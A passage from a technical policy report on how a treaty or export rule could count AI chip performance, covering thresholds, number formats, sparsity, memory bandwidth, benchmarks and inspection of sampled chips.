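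US regulators foresaw that the lower thresholds could gradually come to cover consumer products, so the 2023 rule exempts chips with a TPP below 4,800 that manufacturers neither design nor market for data centres. But 4,800 is also a fixed number, and Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card, with a TPP of about 5,300, was already above it. Exporting one to China required advance notice to the US government.

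General-purpose processors (CPUs), which run ordinary software, have begun to reach the thresholds too. In an analysis of more than 900 products with data up to 2024, CSET found that Tesla's D1 chip and three CPUs from Tachyum might need a full licence for export to China. Thirteen of Intel's Xeon server processors appeared to fall under the lighter procedure. CSET thinks regulators probably didn't intend to control CPUs, since the rule's list of example chips leaves them out. It expects more CPUs to cross the thresholds as designers add circuits for matrix arithmetic.

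Scoring a CPU also takes more judgement than scoring an AI chip, because its datasheet rarely gives the number of AI operations per second. CSET usually had to calculate it:

operations per second = operations per core per cycle × number of cores × cycles per second

The clock speed is a problem because CPUs have a guaranteed base speed and a faster boost speed, and regulators hadn't said which to use. Consider a CPU with 64 cores that each do 2,048 8-bit operations per cycle. Its TPP is about 2,000 at a base speed of 1.9 GHz and about 3,000 at a boost speed of 2.9 GHz. If its logic dies have a total area of 1,500 square millimetres, the CPU falls under the lighter procedure at the boost speed but isn't covered by the rule at the base speed. CSET used the boost speed where it could, since TPP is supposed to be a theoretical maximum.

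Some companies use CPUs for AI, so exempting all CPUs, though simple, would leave some AI hardware uncounted. CSET reports that the South Korean cloud company Naver was replacing Nvidia's GPUs with Xeons as the main hardware for certain AI applications. Ten million CPUs with a TPP of 3,000 would have the same total score as 1.9 million H100s. They would do less useful AI work than the score suggests, because few CPUs have high-bandwidth memory, but they would still have to be counted under a tight cap.

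Drafters therefore need separate rules for revising the threshold and the cap. The threshold may have to rise to keep ordinary computers out of the treaty, but raising it in line with the best AI chips would be a mistake. In 2022 the US threshold of 4,800 was about 30 percent of the H100's score. Thirty percent of Rubin's score is at least 42,000, and a threshold that high would leave the H100, the H200 and the B200 uncontrolled, even though all three can do as much computing as when they were new.

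## Choosing which number formats count

An AI chip has several peak speeds, one for each length of number it can process. It handles short numbers faster than long ones, and manufacturers often advertise the speed for the shortest. A cap on computing performance therefore has to specify which number formats count and how much weight an operation in each one gets.

### How a chip stores a number in 16, 8 or 4 bits

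Floating-point formats work like scientific notation. In 6.02 × 10²³, the 6.02 gives the digits and the 23 gives the size. A chip does the same with powers of two, using one bit for the sign, some for the exponent (the size) and the rest for the mantissa (the digits).

| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Possible bit patterns | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 (16-bit) | 8 | 7 | 65,536 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
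| FP16 (16-bit) | 5 | 10 | 65,536 | 65,504 |
| FP8 (8-bit, E4M3 version) | 4 | 3 | 256 | 448 |
| FP4 (4-bit) | 2 | 1 | 16 | 6 |

The only values FP4 can represent are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives.

To multiply two floating-point numbers, a chip adds their exponents and multiplies their mantissas. As in long multiplication, it multiplies every digit of one mantissa by every digit of the other. A BF16 mantissa has eight binary digits (seven stored, plus an implied leading 1), so the circuit forms 64 one-digit products. It forms 16 for FP8 and four for FP4.

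The multiplier therefore shrinks faster than the length of the numbers. But the chip also has to move the numbers to the multiplier and add up the results, and Nvidia's matrix circuits produce a 32-bit total however short the inputs are. Wires that carry one 16-bit number can carry two 8-bit numbers or four 4-bit ones, so designers commonly double the speed each time they halve the length. A designer who wants to more than double the 4-bit speed can add more 4-bit circuits.

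### How shared scales keep 4-bit numbers usable

A model's numbers vary too much in size for FP4 to store directly. Block-scaled formats solve this by storing one scale factor for each small group of numbers. Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes the two main 4-bit versions. MXFP4, an open industry standard, groups 32 numbers under a scale that must be a power of two. NVFP4, Nvidia's own format, groups 16 numbers under an 8-bit floating-point scale and adds one 32-bit scale for the whole matrix.

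Suppose the largest number in a block is 0.30 and another is 0.07. NVFP4 can use a scale of about 0.05, which turns 0.30 into 6, the top of the FP4 range. The 0.07 becomes 1.4, rounds to 1.5 and comes back as 0.075. MXFP4's scale has to be a power of two, and the smallest one that keeps the block in range is 0.0625. The 0.30 becomes 4.8, rounds to 4 and comes back as 0.25, an error of 17 percent in the most important number in the block.

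The scales also take up memory, so an MXFP4 number uses 4.25 bits on average and an NVFP4 number uses 4.5. This fits Nvidia's statement that NVFP4 needs about 1.8 times less memory than FP8. A treaty that multiplies speed by bit length should say that NVFP4 counts as four bits. Otherwise someone will argue for 4.5, which would raise the score by an eighth.

### Structured sparsity

Many numbers in a neural network are close to zero and contribute little to the result. Under 2:4 structured sparsity, at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are exactly zero. The chip stores the other two with a note of their positions and skips the multiplications by zero, so the job can take half the time. Manufacturers count the skipped operations as if the chip had done them, so the advertised speed is double the dense speed, which is the speed without sparsity. The chip designer Qualcomm (2025) warns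 that speed figures can mislead people who don't know whether a figure is sparse or dense.

Leaving out half the numbers is a useful saving only if the model still works without them. Nvidia gives a sparse figure for running models on Rubin but a dense one for training them.

Rubin does have one built-in use for sparsity. When a model processes text, it calculates a score for how much each word should influence every other word. Nvidia says Rubin can keep two out of every four of these scores and use only those in the next multiplication. That speeds up one stage of the work on long documents, but it doesn't make the whole chip run at its sparse speed.

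### One chip, many speeds

| Format | Advertised speed | Dense speed | Rubins allowed by a cap of 10²¹ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit (NVFP4) | 50,000 | 35,000 | 29,000 |
| 8-bit (FP8) | 17,500 | 17,500 | 57,000 |
| 16-bit | 4,000 | 4,000 | 250,000 |
| TF32 (19 bits in use) | 2,000 | 2,000 | 500,000 |
| 32-bit | 130 | 130 | 7.7 million |
| 64-bit | 33 | 33 | 30 million |

*Nvidia's figures for one Rubin package, in trillions of operations per second. The last column uses dense speeds.*

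The advertised 4-bit speed is 12.5 times the dense 16-bit speed. Going from 16 bits to 8 multiplies the speed by 4.4, going from 8 to 4 doubles it, and sparsity adds another 43 percent.

The choice of number format also affects how much chips appear to improve over time. Nvidia's V100 had a headline speed of about 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second in 2017. Rubin's headline speed is 400 times as high, but its 16-bit speed is only 32 times as high. Epoch AI also notes that better number formats have added to the 36 percent annual improvement it measured for 16-bit arithmetic.

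Suppose a treaty limits annual production to 10²¹ FLOP/s, roughly the combined 16-bit speed of a million H100s, but doesn't specify a number format. The limit would allow 20,000 Rubins if counted by their advertised 4-bit speed, or 30 million if counted by their 64-bit speed. Nvidia could plausibly defend the 64-bit reading, since supercomputer rankings have traditionally used 64-bit arithmetic.

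Drafters should also avoid the word "FLOP" if they want to cover every AI chip, because it refers only to floating-point operations. A chip built entirely for whole-number (integer) arithmetic would have a speed of zero FLOP/s.

Even if a treaty names a format, officials can miscount performance by copying numbers from the wrong line of a specification. Nvidia lists 360 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second for the GB200 rack, which holds 72 Blackwell packages, and 288 quadrillion for the newer Rubin rack. The GB200 figure includes sparsity and the Rubin figure doesn't. With dense figures for both, Rubin is 60 percent faster, but comparing the listed figures makes it look 20 percent slower.

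### When multiplying by bit length works

TPP, the US export-control score, multiplies speed by bit length to make the formats comparable. The next table does this for three chips.

| Format | B200 (in a GB200) | B300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2,500 (40,000) | 2,500 (40,000) | 4,000 (64,000) |
| 8-bit | 5,000 (40,000) | 5,000 (40,000) | 17,500 (140,000) |
| 4-bit | 10,000 (40,000) | 15,000 (60,000) | 35,000 (140,000) |

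*Dense speed in trillions of operations per second, with speed times bit length in brackets.*

For the B200, as for the H100, the inflation cancels completely, and the score is the same whichever row the regulator uses.

The B300 has the same 16-bit and 8-bit speeds as this version of the B200, but Nvidia raised its 4-bit speed by half, to three times the 8-bit speed. Wccftech lists the same dense figures. Because speed more than doubles when the bit length halves, the two changes don't cancel, and the B300's TPP is 60,000. A manufacturer would use 50 percent more quota for it than for this B200, even if the buyer never used 4-bit numbers. On Rubin, speed more than doubles one step earlier, between 16 and 8 bits.

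A technical note in the export rule bases the TPP of a chip that handles both sparse and dense matrices on "processing of dense matrices (e.g., without sparsity)" (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, 2025). Without this provision, the B200 and the B300 would both score 80,000 and Rubin 200,000. The note also requires officials to assume the highest speed that the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. In its worked example, 600 trillion 8-bit integer operations count the same as 300 trillion 16-bit floating-point operations, so using integer formats doesn't exempt a chip.

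A treaty could copy this wording almost unchanged, but it should also require manufacturers to publish the dense speed for every format. An official who had only the B300's sparse 4-bit speed might halve it, following the usual rule, and get 10,000 instead of 15,000. The chip's score would then be 40,000, a third too low.

### Training in short formats

Whether a treaty can ignore chips' 8-bit and 4-bit speeds depends on whether AI developers can do useful work with those formats. Developers already train models with 8-bit numbers. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model largely in 8-bit arithmetic in 2024, and by September 2025 Nvidia was describing 8-bit training as widely adopted. Nvidia's 8-bit reference model followed DeepSeek's methods and those of an earlier Nvidia model. It used one scale for each 128 × 128 block of the model's weights (the numbers it learns) and kept only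 the layers in its first block and last two blocks in 16 bits.

Training a model with 4-bit numbers is harder than with 8-bit numbers. In the 2025 paper, Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), mostly in NVFP4, and compared it with the 8-bit model. The main measure was loss, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. The 4-bit model's loss was less than 1 percent higher for most of the run and slightly more than 1.5 percent higher at the end.

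That gap had little effect on most tests. On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, the 4-bit model scored 62.58 percent and the 8-bit model 62.62. The 4-bit model was slightly better at mathematics and about three points worse at coding, though Nvidia suspects the coding difference is partly noise.

Nvidia needed several techniques to make 4-bit training work. One was to round some numbers at random. For example, 1.2 lies between 1 and 1.5, so the chip rounds it up 40 percent of the time and down 60 percent, and the errors cancel out on average. Nvidia also kept some of the linear layers, which together do most of the multiplying, in 16 bits. It did this for 16 percent of them, and training broke down when it put them all in 4 bits.

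Two papers from 2026 show that 4-bit operations can also train larger models. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes 4-bit pretraining of a 120-billion-parameter model on a corpus of 25 trillion tokens. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a 550-billion-parameter model that uses 55 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 20 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, its training took 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than six times the ceiling in MIRI's draft agreement.

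To measure how much training in 4 bits worsens a model, Nvidia took copies of Ultra at three points in its training and continued each one in 16 bits for 74 billion tokens. Switching to 16 bits lowered the loss by less than 0.4 percent on average. The test probably understates the difference somewhat, because every copy had already been trained in 4 bits on at least 5 trillion tokens. A model trained in 16 bits from the start might have had an even lower loss, but a second run on that scale would have been very expensive.

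In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) did make full comparisons, using smaller models and 1 trillion tokens. Their best method left a gap of just under 1.2 percent for an 8-billion-parameter model and about 0.8 percent for a 30-billion-parameter one. They still had to keep the last 15 percent of the network in 16 bits. With every layer in 4 bits, the 8-billion-parameter model trained normally for about 300 billion tokens and then failed.

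### How much is a 4-bit operation worth?

Doing that last 15 percent in 16 bits can cut a chip's average speed by more than half. A Rubin's peak speed is 35 quadrillion operations per second in 4 bits and 4 quadrillion in 16 bits. If it does 85 percent of its operations in 4 bits and 15 percent in 16 bits, all at peak speed, its average speed is 1/(0.85/35 + 0.15/4), or 16.2 quadrillion, which is slightly below its 8-bit peak. The 16-bit layers take more than half the time. If the last layers can use 8 bits instead, which Nvidia's 2025 paper allows for, the average rises to 30.4 quadrillion.

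A model also learns a little less from each 4-bit operation, and Nvidia's 2025 paper gives a rough idea of how much. An 8-billion-parameter model trained in MXFP4 ended with a loss about 2.5 percent above the 16-bit model's, compared with 1.5 percent for NVFP4, and it needed 36 percent more tokens to match the NVFP4 model's loss. If closing each percentage point of the gap takes 36 percent more data, closing a 1.5 percent gap takes about 60 percent more, and a 0.4 percent gap about 13 percent more.

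Together, these figures suggest that 4-bit training on a Rubin is equivalent to between 10 and 27 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second. This range is rough, because the exchange rate surely varies with the size of the model and Ultra kept more than the last 15 percent of its layers in longer formats. But the dense 16-bit speed of 4 quadrillion clearly understates what the chip can do in training, and the advertised 50 quadrillion greatly overstates it. The 8-bit speed of 17.5 quadrillion is about in the middle of the range.

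The comparison also shows that two formats with the same bit length can differ in value. MXFP4 and NVFP4 run at the same speed on Nvidia's chips and would get the same score under any rule based on bit length.

Researchers have tried to write down the cost of short numbers as a formula. Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, propose this one:

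L = (A(ρ_N·N)^(−α) + B(ρ_D·D)^(−β))^γ + ε_f + ε_b + E

Here *L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The two ρ terms adjust *N* and *D* to reflect the harm that short numbers do. *E* is the loss that no model can avoid, and the remaining letters without subscripts are constants fitted to experiments. Earlier formulas had the same general shape but no ε terms, which implied that a developer could always make up for short numbers with a bigger model or more data. Kim and colleagues add ε_f and ε_b for errors that never go away. For example, a weight can keep jumping between two neighbouring 4-bit values.

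The first part of the formula shrinks as models grow but the ε terms don't, so the formula predicts that developers with more computing power should use more bits per number. If that is right, 4-bit speed is worth least in the very large training runs that a cap is mostly meant to slow.

The evidence for that prediction is limited so far. Kim and colleagues fitted the formula to models of up to 0.9 billion parameters and 36 billion tokens. Ultra has about 600 times as many parameters, and its gap was smaller than the gaps in Nvidia's smaller models, though Nvidia measured it differently. The experiments by Kim and colleagues are more useful for showing where precision matters. In a 430-million-parameter model, using 4-bit numbers in the forward pass, when the model makes its predictions, raised the loss by 0.9 to 1.2 percent. Using them in the backward pass, which works out how to correct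 those predictions, raised it by only 0.3 to 0.7 percent. Developers can therefore use different formats for different parts of a training run, so no single format describes the whole run.

The case for counting 4-bit speed is stronger for running finished models. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares the same model in 16 bits and in NVFP4, a 4-bit format. The model solved 52.2 percent of the software problems in SWE-Bench Verified in both formats. With NVFP4, its score fell from 24.4 to 22.1 percent on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and rose from 17.2 to 19.1 percent on GDPval, a test of office tasks. Changes of that size in both directions look mostly like noise. The model also wrote about the same amount of text per task in both formats, so it wasn't making up for lower precision with longer reasoning.

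### Building long numbers out of short ones

A chip can do high-precision arithmetic with low-precision circuits. A score that leaves out short formats, perhaps to protect chips for phones and cameras, could therefore understate a chip's capacity for high-precision work.

A chip can replace one 16-bit multiplication with four 8-bit ones, using the method children learn for multiplying 47 by 36. They split each number into digits, work out 4 × 3, 4 × 6, 7 × 3 and 7 × 6, shift the results into place and add them up. Similarly, the chip can split the eight significant binary digits of a BF16 number into two groups of four, and an FP8 number can hold each group. FP8 covers a much narrower range of sizes than BF16, so the software also has to keep track of scale factors.

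In theory, a chip with Rubin's 8-bit circuits and no 16-bit circuits could do 17.5/4, or about 4.4, quadrillion 16-bit operations per second, slightly more than Rubin's own 16-bit speed. Splitting and scaling the numbers would reduce that speed somewhat, but the chip would score zero under a treaty that counted only built-in 16-bit circuits.

Nvidia appears to use emulation for longer numbers in its commercial chips. Wccftech reproduces a specification that gives Rubin an ordinary 32-bit speed of 130 trillion operations per second, but 400 trillion for multiplying 32-bit matrices. A 32-bit number splits into three BF16 numbers, so multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes nine 16-bit multiplications. A ninth of Rubin's 16-bit speed is 444 trillion operations per second, so the 400 trillion figure looks like emulation with some losses. PNY's datasheet for the same chip also lists 64-bit matrix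 multiplication separately.

Emulation doesn't raise a score that takes the highest product of speed and bit length, because the emulated format always scores lower than the format it runs on. If a chip splits each number into *k* parts, it needs about *k*² short multiplications for each long one, so speed falls by a factor of about *k*² while bit length rises only by a factor of *k*.

### Ways to write the rule

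The table below compares four rules, using the H100 as the unit.

| Rule | B200 (in a GB200) | B300 | Rubin | Rubins allowed in place of 1 million H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit speed | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 247,000 |
| Dense 8-bit speed | 2.5 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 113,000 |
| Highest speed × bit length (TPP) | 2.5 | 3.8 | 8.8 | 113,000 |
| Highest dense speed in any format | 5.1 | 7.6 | 17.7 | 57,000 |

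A fixed reference format is the easiest rule to understand, but chip designers can neglect that format, as Nvidia did in the B300 with 64-bit numbers and with 8-bit integers, once a common format for running models. The GB200 rack does 720 quadrillion 8-bit integer operations per second, while Nvidia's specification for the GB300 rack, which holds 72 of the newer B300s, gives 24 quadrillion. If a treaty had used 8-bit integers as its reference, a B300 would count as a thirtieth of a B200. Drafters could add a floor based on emulation, counting a chip's 16-bit speed as at least a quarter of its 8-bit speed. That would stop a chip from scoring zero, but the count would still exclude any gains from 4-bit circuits.

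Bit weighting counts every format, but it treats a 4-bit operation as worth a quarter of a 16-bit one. The training results suggest it is often worth much more. When developers moved from 16-bit to 8-bit training, they could get up to twice as much work out of an H100, while its TPP stayed the same. On a B200, 4-bit training can bring a further gain, also without changing the chip's TPP. A cap in TPP therefore allows more training work whenever developers learn to use a shorter format, as long as the chip's speed only doubles each time the format's length is halved.

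Counting the highest dense speed in any format, with no weighting, would close that gap. But it would also count speed that buyers may not be able to use against manufacturers' quotas. A B300 would use as much quota as 7.6 H100s, but a company that trained its models in 8 bits would get only as much work from it as from 2.5 H100s. If a designer added circuits for 1-bit numbers, which hardly anyone uses for training, the chip's score could double again.

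Using the highest bit-weighted score, as the export rule does, reduces the overcount but doesn't eliminate it. The same company would have 3.8 H100s counted against the cap and still get the work of 2.5.

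## Measuring what a chip delivers in use

A chip's peak performance is how fast it would compute if its arithmetic circuits were always busy. In practice they often wait for data from memory, for results from other chips, or for software to send the next task. Two chips with the same peak can therefore do very different amounts of useful work, whichever number format a treaty uses to count performance.

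### The roofline calculation

Engineers estimate the effect of memory with a simple model called the roofline:

attainable FLOP/s = the lower of (peak FLOP/s) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

"Operations per byte" means the number of arithmetic operations a chip does for each byte it moves to or from memory. An H100 has a 16-bit peak of 989.5 trillion operations per second and can move 3.35 trillion bytes per second, a ratio of 295 operations per byte. On any task with fewer operations per byte than that, its arithmetic circuits have to wait for data. The H200 has the same peak and faster memory, so its threshold is 206.

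One layer of a neural network might have 4,096 × 4,096 weights, stored as 16-bit numbers. In training, a chip might process 8,192 tokens at once. It does one multiplication and one addition for each weight and token, or 275 billion operations in total. Reading the weights and inputs and writing the outputs moves 168 megabytes. That is about 1,640 operations per byte, so memory speed doesn't limit the chip, which could in theory reach its peak performance.

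A model generates text one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. To write one token for one user, the chip reads all 34 megabytes of the layer's weights but does only 34 million operations, or one per byte. At that ratio, an H100 can do at most 3.35 trillion operations per second, a third of 1 percent of its peak.

| Task | Operations per byte | Limit on an H100 | Limit on an H200 |
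|---|---|---|---|
| Training, 8,192 tokens at once | 1,640 | 990 | 990 |
| Generating text for 1 user | 1 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| Generating text for 64 users | 62 | 210 | 300 |
| Generating text for 512 users | 410 | 990 | 990 |

*Limits in trillions of 16-bit operations per second, for the layer described above.*

Serving many users together helps because the chip reads each weight once and uses it for all of them. But each conversation has its own cache, a store of intermediate results for the text so far, which the chip must reread for every new token. The chip therefore gains less from serving more people as conversations get longer.

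Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through a realistic case in which a rack of 72 GB200 GPUs runs Kimi K2.6, an open model with about a trillion weights. Each user sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back. Arithmetic is the bottleneck when the rack processes the prompts, and takes 1 millisecond per user. When the rack writes the answers, the bottleneck is memory. It spends 868 milliseconds reading the weights a thousand times, plus half a millisecond per user reading the caches.

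Software can overlap the two stages, so the arithmetic circuits process one group's prompts while the memory serves another group's answers. Epoch AI calculates that, even then, memory limits the rack until about 870 users share it.

Links between chips can also cause delays. Suppose many H100s train copies of a 3-billion-parameter model on different text and average their corrections after each step. Each chip must send about 12 gigabytes, which takes 0.24 seconds over a typical network port of 50 gigabytes per second. If each chip processes 8,192 tokens per step, the arithmetic takes 0.15 seconds at peak speed, so the chip waits for the network. With four times as many tokens per step, the arithmetic takes 0.60 seconds, and the transfer can finish while the chip is still computing.

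### Utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak that goes into operations the model needs. For a training run, the usual estimate is:

utilisation = 6 × active parameters × tokens ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s × seconds)

Meta reported a utilisation of 38 to 43 percent when it trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 H100s in 2024. Those figures are percentages of the H100's peak 16-bit performance. The same run's utilisation would be half as high if measured against the 8-bit peak, which is twice as high, so a utilisation figure is hard to interpret without knowing the number format. Data-centre software also reports a "GPU utilisation", which measures how much of the time a chip is running any task. It can be near 100 percent while most of the chip's arithmetic circuits are idle.

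Epoch AI compared its calculation for running finished models with 111 test runs of a similar model, Kimi K2.5, on Nvidia chips. The best fit assumed that chips reach 65 percent of peak arithmetic speed when arithmetic is the bottleneck and 30 percent of peak memory bandwidth when memory is, with a delay of 5 milliseconds per token. The 30 percent looks low partly because it includes time spent moving data between chips. With these corrections, the estimate for a GB200 rack fell from 640,000 output tokens per second to 400,000, about 60 percent of what its peak arithmetic speed would allow.

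That estimate assumes a busy rack. *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) reports tests of Nvidia's Vera Rubin system at different loads. The system produced about 48,900 tokens per second when handling 1,536 requests at once and about 800 when handling five, so utilisation was probably about 60 times lower at the lighter load. However, at the heavier load one request in ten waited more than nine seconds for its first token, compared with 0.2 seconds at the lighter load. A company whose customers expect quick answers therefore has to leave some of its computing power unused.

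Inspectors could in principle read utilisation from the chips themselves. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that H100s already have counters for operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips. Nvidia built these counters for debugging and didn't design them to resist tampering, so a treaty couldn't rely on readings from an owner's data centre. The counters would still be useful in an inspector's own laboratory.

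### When peak and delivered performance diverge

In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an index of how well chips run finished models. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, by Li, compares chips on memory and communication as well as FLOP/s. The index uses the same workload for every chip, modeled on agentic work, in which an AI system carries out a long task in many steps. According to Nexithon Technologies, a GB300 (the B300 sold in 72-GPU racks) scores about 25 times as high as an H100, although its peak 8-bit performance is only 2.5 times as high.

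In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined the index with chip sales data. Capacity for agentic work grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while 8-bit computing performance grew by a factor of 2.6. Each unit of 8-bit performance could therefore do 77 percent more agentic work than a year earlier, and a cap on 8-bit performance would not have prevented that gain.

A cap of one million H100-equivalents, measured by peak 8-bit performance, would allow 400,000 GB300s. By Epoch AI's index, those chips could do as much agentic work as 10 million H100s.

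Faster memory explains part of this, but a GB300 has only about 2.4 times the H100's bandwidth. It also has 288 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80. If a model's weights took up 60 gigabytes on each chip, an H100 would have 20 gigabytes left for users' caches and a GB300 would have 228, so the GB300 could serve about eleven times as many users each time it read the weights. Faster links also help, and Nexithon Technologies reports that the same silicon scores 1.9 times as high on the index in a 72-GPU rack as in an eight-GPU server.

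These are modelled results for one kind of work, and training would probably show a much smaller gap because it depends more on arithmetic speed. The results also depend heavily on the workload. In May, Epoch AI had estimated that the world's capacity to run a fixed model was growing by a factor of 3.4 a year, the same rate as computing performance, with little difference between short and long prompts. Part of the 77 percent gain may also reflect the move from eight-GPU servers to 72-GPU racks, and that part will recur only if manufacturers keep linking more chips together.

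Huawei's Ascend 910C, by contrast, delivers less than its rating suggests. Its rated performance is about 80 percent of an H100's, but it reached only 60 percent in DeepSeek's tests. A cap on rated performance would therefore use up a third more of Huawei's quota than the chip's measured performance justified. The 910C's memory bandwidth is close to the H100's, so immature software is a more likely cause of the shortfall than slow memory.

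DeepSeek's figure is for running models, not training them. It circulated in early 2025 without details of the model, the load or the software, so outsiders can't repeat the test. It may also be out of date, because Huawei and its customers have had almost two years to improve the software.

### Testing sampled chips

An inspecting body would start with the manufacturer's declaration, for which the January 2026 US export rule for the H200 and similar chips is a useful model. Under that rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires exporters to declare five figures for each product: TPP, memory bandwidth, the bandwidth of its connections to other chips, the amount of memory in the package, and peak power use at maximum TPP. Exporters must also explain any change in those figures since launch.

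The rule's definition of memory bandwidth covers all traffic between the processor and memory chips (DRAM), whether the memory is inside or outside the package. If the processor reaches memory through its external connections, the exporter must count that traffic either toward the bandwidth of those connections or as memory bandwidth. But the definition leaves out memory built into the processor, so an SRAM chip such as Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU can read its data very quickly and still have a low score for memory bandwidth.

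The independent laboratory that checks each shipment chooses the sample, so the exporter can't choose which chips are tested. If 1 percent of a large batch were faster than declared, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the faster chips. If 10 percent were faster, a sample of 29 would be enough.

The rule sets these conditions for the laboratory:

- It must have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there.
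- No company based in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, may control it.
- It may not have a financial stake in any party to the sale or benefit from the export, apart from its testing fee.
- It must confirm that the chip's TPP, bandwidths and memory capacity are at or below the declared figures.

The exporter can't ship until it has submitted the laboratory's certificate to the government. The Bureau can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, which suspends the more lenient licensing policy for that laboratory's clients until they find another.

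A treaty could use most of this procedure, but not the clauses on nationality and disqualification. China wouldn't accept results from a laboratory that only the United States could appoint or dismiss. Each side could instead test its own sample from the same batch, with a joint laboratory to settle disagreements.

It is also hard to confirm that a chip is "at or below" a figure. A chip that reaches 700 trillion operations per second in a test can do at least that much, but it might be able to do more. Testers can get close to the true peak with a short program that keeps all its data on the chip, so that memory doesn't slow it down. They also need the design documents to count the circuits and check that the manufacturer hasn't set a low clock speed that customers could later raise.

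### Benchmarks and whole systems

Laboratory tests of peak speed and bandwidth leave out the effect of software and most of the effect of links between chips. A benchmark includes both by timing a complete task. The best-known benchmark suite is MLPerf. Forkast describes it as the standard reference for buyers of AI hardware, with a consortium of 125 members. MLPerf specifies the model, the data and a minimum accuracy, and companies submit results for their own machines.

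Benchmarks have to change as AI changes. Hart reports in *AI Hardware Benchmarks That Beat Peak FLOPS* (2026) that version 6.1 of MLPerf's inference suite, released in September, added tests of agentic work. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, argues that most hardware benchmarks still use artificial requests of fixed length and switch off optimisations that real services rely on. Its own benchmark replays coding sessions and counts how many AI agents a system can serve per megawatt at an acceptable speed. Forkast notes that the company developed this benchmark with Nvidia, whose systems then ranked first.

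A realistic benchmark is expensive to run. SemiAnalysis spent more than $3 million on the data for its agentic benchmark, AgentX, and runs the full set of tests continuously on over 1,000 chips that draw about 2 megawatts. The chips alone would cost tens of millions of dollars at normal prices. These costs are high for a research firm, but an international inspectorate could afford them.

Incentives are a bigger problem. Companies submit to MLPerf because they want their chips to look fast, and they tune their software for months beforehand. Under a production cap, a low score would let a manufacturer make more chips, so it would have reason to submit untuned software, or even to add code that recognised the benchmark and slowed the chip down. In August 2026 Nvidia was advertising up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt for its Vera Rubin racks (Koparkar, 2026, *Up to 30x More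 Work Per Watt*). If a high score used up more of its quota, Nvidia would look for a workload on which the advantage was much smaller.

An inspectorate could respond by accepting results from anyone and using the highest. Rival chipmakers, cloud companies and software firms would then have a reason to show a chip's full performance.

The score would still depend on the test. EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) reports that Amazon's chip was slightly ahead overall but that Nvidia's system began answering sooner. A stricter limit on waiting time could therefore reverse the order. The gaps between chips can also shrink on smaller models. Amazon's guidance for buyers, as reproduced by Nexithon Technologies, lists an H100 at about 3.5 times the throughput of Nvidia's small L4 card, whereas the H100's peak 8-bit performance is 8 times the L4's.

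Tests of agentic work also have to cover whole systems, since the same GPU can score almost twice as high in a larger rack. Storage also affects the results. WEKA, which sells storage software, and the cloud company Nebius tested a server of eight B300s with 512 simultaneous coding sessions. According to Nexithon Technologies, the server produced 3.7 times as many tokens per GPU-hour when it could keep users' caches on shared flash storage. Without that storage, 60 percent of its work on prompts repeated earlier calculations.

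Measuring performance in use is awkward for a cap that counts packages at their final test, because the inspector doesn't yet know which server each package will go into or what storage it will use. The regulator would have to score every package as if it were going into the best available system, so a buyer with an ordinary server would get less computing than the quota assumed.

### Software updates after the sale

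New software can speed up chips that are already in data centres. Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA Blackwell GB300 Continues To Set World Records for MoE Pre-Training* (2026), reports that software alone quadrupled the GB200's performance per watt. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) describes software that runs one DeepSeek model on the B200 at three times the peak throughput of vLLM, a widely used open program for running models. With this software, the B200 was also faster than every comparable GB300 set-up with published results. These are companies' best cases on particular tasks, but even gains half as large would matter more than most errors in a peak score.

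Benchmark operators already retest for this reason. Tom's Hardware reports that the first version of SemiAnalysis' benchmark ran every night to track changes in software, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* commits the company to retesting systems when new software appears.

Retesting creates a legal problem for a cap. Suppose a chip has a benchmark score of 3 H100-equivalents, and its manufacturer uses a quota of one million to make 333,000 of them. A year later, new software triples the chip's score to 9, so the chips already sold can do the work of three million H100s. The regulator could count the difference against next year's quota, but that would punish the manufacturer for software that another company may have written. If the new score applied only to future chips, manufacturers could hold back their best software until they had used up their quotas.

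Manufacturers also need to know a chip's score well before shipping the chip, because they order wafers and memory many months ahead. If the score tripled mid-year, they would have components for chips they were no longer allowed to make.

### Peak, bandwidth or benchmark

A regulator could avoid many of these problems by combining peak performance with memory bandwidth, since both are physical properties that rarely change after manufacture. The export rule sets a separate limit on each, but a quota needs a single number. One simple option is to multiply the two figures and take the square root.

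| Chip | 8-bit peak | Memory bandwidth | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| H200 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| AMD MI325X | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| B300 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Rubin | 8.8 | 6.6 | 7.6 |

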